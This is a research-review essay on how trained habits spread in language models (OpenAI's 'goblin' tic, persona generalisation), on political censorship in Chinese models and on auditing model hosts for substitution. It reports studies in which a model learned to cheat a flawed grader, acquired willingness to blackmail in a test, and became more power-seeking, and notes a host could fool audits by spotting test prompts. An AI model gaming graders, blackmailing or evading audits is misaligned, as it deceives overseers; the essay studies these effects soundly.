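OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of these habits from a reward signal to released products. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and says the level didn't look especially alarming at the time.

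The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", used a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblins. The rate of goblins per response was therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as high with Nerdy as without it.

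OpenAI suspected the training because the habit had grown from one model release to the next. Without that growth, the prompt alone could have explained the habit, since a model told to be whimsical will write whimsically. That would be a deployment-level effect, which disappears when the prompt is removed.

Its staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare how each reward signal had scored answers that the model wrote during RL. For the same task, they compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither word. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The comparison holds the task fixed but not the rest of the writing, so it can't show whether the signal favoured the word itself or the playful prose around it. This makes little difference to the habit's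 growth, since training reinforces the whole answer.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and their frequency rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. The equation above allows for this pattern. If a tic starts at 1 in 1,000 answers under one prompt and 1 in 100,000 under another, and training multiplies the odds equally in both, ten rounds take the first to about 5% and the second to about 0.06%. Both rates have grown more than fiftyfold, but the tic is still far more common under the first prompt. The 78-fold concentration in ChatGPT is therefore compatible with the spread beyond Nerdy.

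OpenAI does not report training the same model without the Nerdy reward for comparison. Its causal account relies on the audit of rewards and the parallel growth, which together make a good case but provide weaker evidence than an experiment would.

The habit then spread further by a second route, because developers reuse answers from RL as examples for SFT. An answer that mentions a goblin and scored highly for its playful style can become one of these examples. The next model learns from it by imitation and mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers can become examples in turn. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

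Research at Google DeepMind suggests that this route can pass on more than what is visible in the text. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Gemini had acquired through SFT, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the remaining examples carry such traits.

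OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Retiring the prompt had removed only the creature words that the prompt caused, and the rest came from GPT-5.5's weights.

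### The instruction in Codex

OpenAI's employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Retraining the model would have taken time, so the company added a line to the instructions that Codex sends with every request. Outsiders found the line when OpenAI published those instructions on GitHub. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the line barred the model from mentioning any of the creatures on a list, or any other animal, unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The listed creatures, including pigeons, match the tics that OpenAI had found in the training data. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

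OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, for users who want the creatures back. This is a small-scale subtraction test, and the habit returns. OpenAI gives no figures for how many goblins the instruction prevents.

In an experiment on a much smaller model, a written instruction suppressed most of a trained behaviour, but not all of it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which the original model always refused. With no system prompt, the fine-tuned model accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%. The original model accepted none under the same prompt, so the remaining acceptances came from the changed weights. An instruction may have a quite different effect on goblins in GPT-5.5, but there is no reason to expect it to work perfectly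 there either.

### Why the habit didn't stay with Nerdy

Zhao and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the goblin story. They took answers containing the word "Goblin", fine-tuned a model on them under one fixed system prompt, and counted goblins under that prompt and under others. The quantity that SFT minimises in such a case is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\log f_\theta(y\,|\,s,x)\bigr],$$

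where $x$ is the user's question, $y$ the example answer, $s$ the training prompt and $f_\theta$ the model's probability for the answer. Only the training prompt $s$ appears in it. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for leaving its replies under other prompts as they were, and the same weights produce all of them.

How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, the closest in the experiment to Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a rate about 62 percentage points higher there than under other prompts.

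They propose that a model has a default character, the ordinary helpful assistant, which also influences how it behaves when a prompt asks for another character. Training under a prompt that leaves the default in place would change this shared part, so the new habit would appear everywhere. Training under a more unusual prompt would have a more local effect. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their default position before any fine-tuning. They then compared 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours, 15 training prompts and two base models. Prompts further from the default produced narrower habits, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

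On this account, a habit learned under Nerdy should have stayed mostly with Nerdy, and the 78-fold concentration suggests that it largely did. But GPT-5.5 had the habit with no Nerdy personality, and another of Zhao and colleagues' results may explain why. They first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under a different prompt. The earlier round cut the gap between the training prompt and the others from 63.5 points to 4.8. If creature-filled answers had entered the general examples for one round of training, later personality training would have spread the habit much more easily. Nobody has tested this on OpenAI's models.

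Training can limit this spread. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the model's replies under its default prompt, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that mentioned goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% outside the training prompt. Under the training prompt, it stayed at about 60%.

The same problem occurs with more serious habits. In an RL experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which the model could satisfy by writing its own meaningless test. Before training, it never did this. Afterwards, it cheated on about half of the problems under the training prompt, and on 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty in place, the model cheated on at most 0.2% of problems under every prompt the team tried, and it kept most of its improvement in real programming.

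Strengthening one trait in a model can also change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models, using prompts, examples, SFT or RL, and measured the effect on the rest. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target. For example, SFT for cooperativeness made models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and SFT for claiming to be sentient often made them more power-seeking. The researchers ran each combination only once and used an AI judge to score the answers, so any single pairing may be a fluke. The broad patterns look more reliable, because the side effects of SFT in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the others. The side effects of RL were rather different from those of SFT, with a correlation of only 0.42.

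People who train models mostly can't predict such side effects yet. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the effects of SFT, its best forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Apollo Research published in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It notes that most of the current discussion relies on qualitative arguments.

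Trained behaviour can also spread in useful ways. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered.

### Political censorship inside nine models

OpenAI did not intend to train the goblin behaviour into its models. The way some Chinese models treat politically sensitive subjects looks far more deliberate, and researchers can examine what happens inside these models because their weights are public. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied nine open-weight models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters from Microsoft and four Chinese developers.

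Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, such as the Tiananmen Square killings, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each with a similar question about something else. Frank used these pairs to look inside the models, and a second set of 32 questions, each with a Western parallel, to test what the models say. For instance, the question about Tiananmen was paired with one about the Kent State shootings in the United States. Frank also asked the models 16 questions in Chinese.

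The results fit a three-stage description. The model's activations register that a subject is sensitive (detection), training has linked this signal to a way of responding (routing), and the model then produces an answer of that kind (output). Frank offers this as a description rather than a map of actual circuits, and says other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

The outputs differed enormously. Human reviewers read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models and could put an answer in more than one category:

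| Model | Refused | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasive | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-4-9B | 12% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-mini | 0% | 34% | 19% | 59% | 9% |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 3% | 22% | 12% | 94% |
| DeepSeek's R1 7B | 0% | 0% | 34% | 41% | 78% |

A test that counted only refusals would rank GLM-4 as the most censored of the four, although it was by far the most accurate. It would also make Alibaba's newer models look less censored than its older ones. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 4 of the 16 Chinese questions. The two Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, refused none by the same count, but an AI judge gave their answers the maximum score for party framing. That judge is unreliable on fine distinctions. In another sample, it labelled 45% of answers as politically evasive, while a human labelled 16% that way. But the reviewers also read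 Qwen2.5-7B's answers themselves and found propaganda in 94% of them, so the basic pattern doesn't depend on the AI judge.

The language of the question also mattered. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including the provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. This is probably the clearest evidence in the study that training can stop a model from sharing knowledge that is still in its weights.

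### What a perfect detector proves

To show that the models register sensitive subjects, Frank trained linear probes to sort sensitive questions from ordinary ones. The probes were right 100% of the time, in every model and at every layer tested. Frank warns that this result proves almost nothing about whether the models have a built-in political detector, because probes that sorted questions about food from questions about technology also scored 100%. So did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, at nearly every layer, even though those labels had no real pattern to detect.

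The reason is elementary algebra. Each question gives a vector $h_k$ of activations, with 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B, and the probe looks for a vector $w$ with

$$w\cdot h_k = y_k \quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,48,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for a sensitive question and 0 for an ordinary one. That makes 48 equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as no $h_k$ is a combination of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including one chosen by tossing coins.

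In a better test, Frank trained probes on five of the six sensitive subjects and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 91.7% and 100%, while the shuffled labels gave about 50% in a similar held-out test, no better than guessing. So the models seem to represent political sensitivity as a general idea. But the test was small, with two to eight questions in each held-out subject, and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results.

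Accurate detection of sensitive subjects doesn't show that a model censors them. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Frank's Western control, scored 97.9% on the same test. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that Frank examined separately, also detected sensitive subjects, yet it refused none of the English questions and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. Frank takes Yi as a case of detection without routing. But the only evidence on Yi's behaviour is its refusal rate, since the propaganda scores don't include it, so by Frank's own argument Yi might be steering its answers in ways that refusals don't measure.

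To test whether the internal signal affects behaviour, Frank suppressed it in four models while they answered. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, with one substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and another 20% gave the wrong date. In that model, the signal for "sensitive" seems to overlap with the knowledge of what happened.

In the other three models, suppressing the signal increased accurate answers only slightly, from 15 to 17 of 32, and reduced evasive answers from 6 to 4. Frank concludes that these models answered accurately once the signal was gone, which suggests a larger change than the counts show. The models had refused only 4 to 10% of questions to begin with, so there was little censorship by refusal to remove.

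Frank also compared the political signal with the one for ordinary safety refusals. Both are directions in the space of activations, which a researcher finds by subtracting the average activations for one group of prompts from the average for another. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. With 120 pairs of safety prompts, the cosine between the political and safety directions was close to 0 in Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi, so political censorship and safety refusal seem to be largely separate in those models. For Yi it was 0.06, down from an earlier estimate of 0.83 based on only 8 pairs. In Zhipu's GLM-4, the result depended on which political questions Frank used to define the direction. A direction from Qwen3-8B had almost nothing in common with GLM-4's own, so a direction found in one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

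### Refusing and skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction tied to refusal in the activations of eight chat models. A prompt's position along that direction tracked how likely the model was to refuse it. Pushing the activations towards refusal raised Gemma-2B's average probability of refusing harmless instructions from 1% to 100%, and pushing them the other way made refusals rarer. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, though all eight models had under 10 billion parameters.

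They found a different habit in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Cyberey and Evans tested three smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On politically sensitive prompts, the models often closed the reasoning section at once, without writing anything in it:

| Model size | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Sensitive prompts |
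|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| 7 billion | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| 32 billion | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression". DeepSeek had noted that its models sometimes skip their reasoning, so an empty reasoning section doesn't always mean censorship, but the difference between subjects is far too large for a general glitch to explain. The models had skipped the reasoning on nearly all the sensitive prompts they refused. On a further 33 to 44% of sensitive prompts, they skipped it and answered without any refusal phrase, and many of those answers kept close to the Chinese government's position. A count of refusals would miss these answers too.

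The skipping also had its own direction in the activations. Its strength is easier to measure than a refusal's, because a single token shows whether the model is about to reason or stop, without anyone having to judge an answer's wording. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this direction matched the behaviour more closely than the refusal direction matched refusal. When Cyberey and Evans pushed against the direction, the model reasoned again, and in one example it listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. They show this in a few chosen examples and do not count how often the recovered answers were accurate.

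The 7-billion-parameter model had quite different refusal rates in the two studies. Cyberey and Evans found refusal phrases in 32% of its answers to sensitive prompts, while Frank's reviewers found no refusals among 32 Chinese-language answers. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap, because one of Cyberey and Evans's two prompt sets consists of questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused.

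These models probably learned to skip their reasoning by imitation. Qwen2.5 didn't write its reasoning in DeepSeek's format until DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs, and it most likely learned to leave the reasoning section empty from those same outputs, much as GPT-5.5 picked up its references to goblins.

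## How can an outsider tell whether the weights or the deployment produced an answer?

When a chatbot doesn't answer a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square, the cause may be its training or a filter around it. Researchers have studied this most closely in Chinese chatbots. Chinese law requires chatbot companies to keep certain political content out of their answers, and they use both training and filters to do so. Some of these companies publish their weights, so researchers can apply the subtraction test.

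### What five services sent and what they showed

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 sensitive questions and put each one in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every question into every service five times, each time in a new chat with web search enabled.

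Researchers recorded each conversation twice. One program saved what the browser displayed, and another decrypted and saved the data arriving from the company's server. If the data contains an answer that the browser didn't display, something removed the answer after the model wrote it.

When researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw a connection error and a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. The weights had produced the answer and the deployment had removed it, but no one could have been certain of that from the screen alone.

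The table shows how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

Someone who asks each question only once would see fewer blocks than these counts. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the questions at least once, but only 504 of its 1,200 runs (42%). The counts also leave out refusals and slanted answers that the model wrote itself, so Doubao's low total doesn't mean it is the most open of the five.

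### Which blocks repeat

An input filter checks the question, which is the same in every run, so it should give the same result each time. Qwen's input filter blocked 33 questions in all five runs, for a total of 165 blocks. Input blocks by DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao also repeated in all five runs. Baidu-Chat blocked only one run at the input.

An output filter reads the answer, and the answer changes from run to run. Counting each service and written form separately, 349 questions met an output block at least once, but only 29 met one in all five runs. If a filter blocks a share $p$ of a model's answers to some question, and the runs are independent, the chance of five blocks in five runs is

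$$p^5.$$

That is 59% when $p$ is 0.9 and 8% when $p$ is 0.6. The observed share, 29 in 349, is also about 8%. The real questions must have had very different values of $p$, because almost any answer to some of them would contain the sensitive words. DeepSeek blocked its answer to the question about China's leader in at least four of five runs in each written form, presumably because a correct answer must include Xi's name.

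Another cause of the inconsistency is that Kimi stopped 121 runs after the web search, before the model had written anything, so those runs had no output to block.

Refusals from training vary too. Ablove and colleagues noticed some short refusals that arrived as normal model output, with no sign of a block. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in three of the five runs. Slanted answers also varied between runs. When the researchers asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why former foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, it described a normal rotation of officials in one run. In the other four, it cited the official report of the dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair.

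If a refusal appears only some of the time when the same prompt is repeated, it could come from an output filter or from the weights, and the tester needs other evidence to tell which. A refusal that appears every time suggests an input filter but doesn't prove there is one, because training can make a refusal so likely that it appears nearly every time.

### Error codes, vanishing text and missing text

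The clearest sign that the deployment produced an answer is an error code. When DeepSeek or Kimi blocked a conversation, the server data listed a content filter as the reason for stopping. Qwen's error message showed that the text had failed an inspection, and whether it failed at the input or the output stage. Users may not see any of this, since DeepSeek's input block appeared on screen as an ordinary refusal with no warning.

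Developers who use an API can see the error codes for rejected requests directly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) records DeepSeek's API rejecting correctly formatted requests with the message "Content Exists Risk", and OpenAI's API rejecting prompts for safety reasons with an error missing from OpenAI's documentation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar rejections from Qwen3 Max, a closed Alibaba model, and interprets them as a filter blocking the question before it reaches the model.

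Vanishing text is the next best sign of deployment-level control. Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek sometimes briefly displayed part of an answer, then replaced it with an error. The data sent to the user's computer often contained nearly the whole answer, since the cut-off answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average almost as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the complete answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

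If the server sends no part of an answer, a filter probably acted before the model began to write. Sometimes the server sent search results but nothing after them, so the block came between the search and the answer. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so Ablove and colleagues combined weaker clues, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject and a stock sentence that arrived all at once instead of piece by piece.

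Stock wording alone is weak evidence that a filter, rather than the weights, produced a refusal. DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same two-sentence refusal 36 times without any sign of a block, ending "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses." DeepSeek's R1 model writes the same two sentences when other people run it, so the wording can come from the weights.

Web search complicates all of these tests. Of the prompts that were not blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88% when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one. Search results may bring sensitive material into the answer, or DeepSeek may search more often on sensitive questions. Either way, the search setting has to be the same in any comparison between two services, or between a service and its weights.

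### What remains when R1 runs without DeepSeek's service

In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues studied censorship in the version of R1 that DeepSeek distributes for others to run. They collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 English prompts.

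R1 refused outright on only 2.7% of these. On the rest, it gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position. In both cases it skipped its written reasoning, as Cyberey and Evans found with smaller DeepSeek models. DeepSeek's filters can't explain this behaviour in a copy that runs elsewhere, so it comes from the weights. The company Perplexity later had to retrain R1 to remove it.

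The 10,030 prompts can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors, because of how they were chosen. In a second test, which gives a better idea, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the topics. Its lowest rate was two thirds, on the Great Leap Forward. Trained behaviour can therefore be almost as regular as a list of banned words, so perfect repetition doesn't prove that there is a filter.

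The language of the question made a large difference. When Naseh and colleagues translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% only because they had selected prompts that R1 censored in English. Frank saw a similar difference between English and Chinese in GLM-Z1. A tester who asks the hosted service in Chinese and the downloaded weights in English could easily mistake an effect of language for a filter on the hosted service.

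For comparison with R1, Naseh and colleagues also tried the prompts on DeepSeek-V3, the general model behind the chatbot that Ablove and colleagues tested. They ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud, and it censored 13.4% of the prompts. They had picked the prompts because R1 failed on them, so the comparison is biased against R1. But V3 clearly retains some censorship outside DeepSeek's own service, and most of its outright refusals concerned Tiananmen.

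### What the distilled models inherited

DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from about 800,000 of R1's outputs. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in them. Depending on the model, 15 to 30 of the 10,030 prompts (0.15% to 0.30%) triggered it.

This is hard to reconcile with Cyberey and Evans, who found that three of the same six models skipped their reasoning on most sensitive prompts. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. The two teams used different prompts, and their software may have formatted the prompts differently, but the published results don't show which difference matters. Until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same set-up, the claim that the distilled models inherited R1's censorship applies only to a particular way of running them.

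In a further experiment, Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, mixing in some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these, about 3% of the data, the new model censored 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 10 stock answers it censored 82%, and with 10 flat refusals it censored 98.5%. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, but the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects, and the model also began to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions. So whether a distilled model inherits censorship could depend on a handful of examples in a very large training set.

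### Comparing R1's reasoning with its answers

Users can read R1's reasoning as well as its answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used this to look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, then checked whether the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and in the answer. For comparison, they also asked it about 20 ordinary topics.

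DeepSeek's API gave no answer on twelve topics. It rejected four with the "Content Exists Risk" error and returned a blank for the other eight. On another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. These topics were mostly criticisms of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action.

None of the 20 ordinary topics showed this pattern, but even at a true rate of 11%, a sample of 20 would show no cases about one time in ten. In a broader comparison, sensitive and ordinary topics did differ significantly in how many keywords carried over from reasoning to answer. The count of 72 is rough, because an answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords.

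Qiu and colleagues then fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated the result as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "government" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. This part of the audit is weaker because R1 writes its reasoning and its answer as one continuous text, with no separate stage at which V3 would take over. Two models will also choose different words even without censorship, and V3 has some censorship of its own.

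Attribution is difficult mainly because every prompt went through DeepSeek's own API. The four error codes probably came from the deployment, but the 72 answers could reflect either training or a filter that replaced the text, and the audit can't distinguish between the two. Running the same 646 prompts on the downloaded weights would help, because any answer that still omitted its subject would have to come from the weights.

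R1 wrote reasoning that mentioned the topic for all 634 topics that got an answer through the API. In R1dacted's tests of the free-standing model, it skipped its reasoning on most sensitive questions. The hosted model looks less censored than the free-standing one on this measure, whereas an added filter would make it look more censored. A subtraction test would help to explain this difference, but comparing the two studies doesn't amount to one because their wording, language and set-up all differed.

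### Newer models

All of these models are old now. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the versions of Kimi and Qwen that Ablove and colleagues tested have had several successors. The block counts apply to the five services as they were in one week of March 2025.

Measurements from 2026 cover newer models, but mostly through hosted services, where the weights and the deployment both affect the answer. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts supporting various claims. One set had 50 harmless political facts, and another had 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the 1989 protests. They presented each claim to the models in four ways.

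| Model | Complied with harmless claims | Complied with China-critical claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |

GLM 5.2 shows that a Chinese developer's model need not have this gap. For Kimi K3, an error code makes it possible to partly separate the two levels. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer, and the 24% compliance rate counts those blocks as refusals. Even if Kimi K3 would have complied with all 55, its rate would have been about 52%, still far below 88%. The input filter therefore explains at most part of the gap. The rest could come from the weights, a system prompt or a filter that returns no error code, and Quelle and colleagues say they can't separate training from filtering.

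Another approach is to change one detail of a request and keep the rest the same. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. General caution can't explain that difference, but either a trained model or a filter could respond to the word "China". The gap also appeared among open-weight models, which suggests that the weights may be responsible, though Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the two levels.

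Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, found two filters by accident while testing models on a guessing game. The game required sending up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia in one prompt, which Moonshot's service rejected. Potash located the paragraphs responsible by repeatedly halving the text, which takes about ten steps for each. Moonshot's filter blocked three paragraphs, about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. Z.ai's filter blocked only the one about the activist. No question in the game was about politics, so a user would have had little reason to suspect political censorship.

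In one of Potash's checks, Moonshot's filter blocked ten out of ten identical requests, but it had let the same request through twice before. Repeated runs are therefore comparable only if they are made close together in time.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) comes closest to testing a recent model with its developer's deployment removed. The benchmark asks routine questions about company annual reports, such as total revenue. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused 20 of them on Moonshot's own API and answered all 20 through a third-party host. If the two hosts ran the same weights, the refusals came from Moonshot's deployment. A careful version of this test would ask each question several times on both hosts, because questions chosen for a single refusal will tend to be answered more often when asked again, even through the same API.

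### Does the other host serve the weights it names?

The comparison can also mislead because the other host may have its own filters. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) sent requests for malicious code to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, through a free third-party host. The host returned a "forbidden" error for 123 prompts, while harmless requests from the same account worked normally. Someone who assumed that the host added no filters would have wrongly attributed those 123 refusals to the weights.

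The host may also be running a different model. Large models are expensive to run, so a host can save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper one or with a compressed copy, whose weights it has rounded to fewer digits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the obvious checks and found most of them weak:

- Asking the model for its name fails if the host adds a system prompt that tells it to claim another one.
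- A classifier trained on sample text can separate different models well, but it did no better than a coin toss between a model and its compressed copy.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one test of general knowledge and its compressed copy scored 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of many replies lost its power once the host mixed in only 20% of replies from the compressed copy.

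Requiring a host's replies to match those of a reference copy exactly would lead outsiders to accuse honest hosts. Cai and colleagues asked several hosts and their own machines for the most likely reply to each of 100 prompts, and the replies never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed. Token probabilities were the strongest evidence, but many hosts don't reveal them.

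*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the claimed model's weights. The test accounts for differences between honest hosts. One might run the model at a higher temperature, another penalise repeated words, and a third add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it.

The tester feeds each reply through the claimed model and measures how surprising every token is. Let $s_t$ be the surprise of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the average surprise that the model would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance. At temperature $T$, the reply's score is

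$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \bigl(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

A score near 0 means the reply is typical of the claimed model, and a score above 3 means the model would rarely write it. The tester then picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. This mostly cancels the effect of a change in settings, which shifts all the scores together. If a substitute model wrote only some of the replies, their scores still differ from the rest.

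Finally, the tester counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the real model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of temperature, word penalties, system prompts and numerical precision. For each combination, they found the count that it would exceed only 5% of the time, and they used the largest of these counts. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 in 200. If a host replaces 10% of replies, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, and the test detects the substitution only if at least eight replies score above 3.

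Mei and colleagues checked the test on 26 ordinary hosts of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B that they treated as honest. The highest false-alarm rate for any host was 6.9%. When a host used a substitute model for 10% of requests, a test of 200 requests caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. Two earlier methods caught no substitution when they were made to tolerate the same range of honest settings. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

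Substitution is hard to detect when the substitute is a closely related model. When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model, produced 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution in 33 to 69% of audits in three of the four set-ups. In the fourth, which used long replies from the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected it, even when the old model produced a quarter of the replies.

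The range of settings tried matters as much as the statistics. Without word penalties in that range, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. It also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A flag therefore means that the text doesn't fit these weights under the settings tried, which can happen because the host uses the wrong weights or because it deploys the right ones in an unusual way.

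A host could pass the audit and still treat questions about Taiwan differently, because the audit uses everyday prompts, including code and mathematics. Cai and colleagues point out that a host could also recognise test prompts and serve the genuine model only for those.

### When nobody outside has the weights

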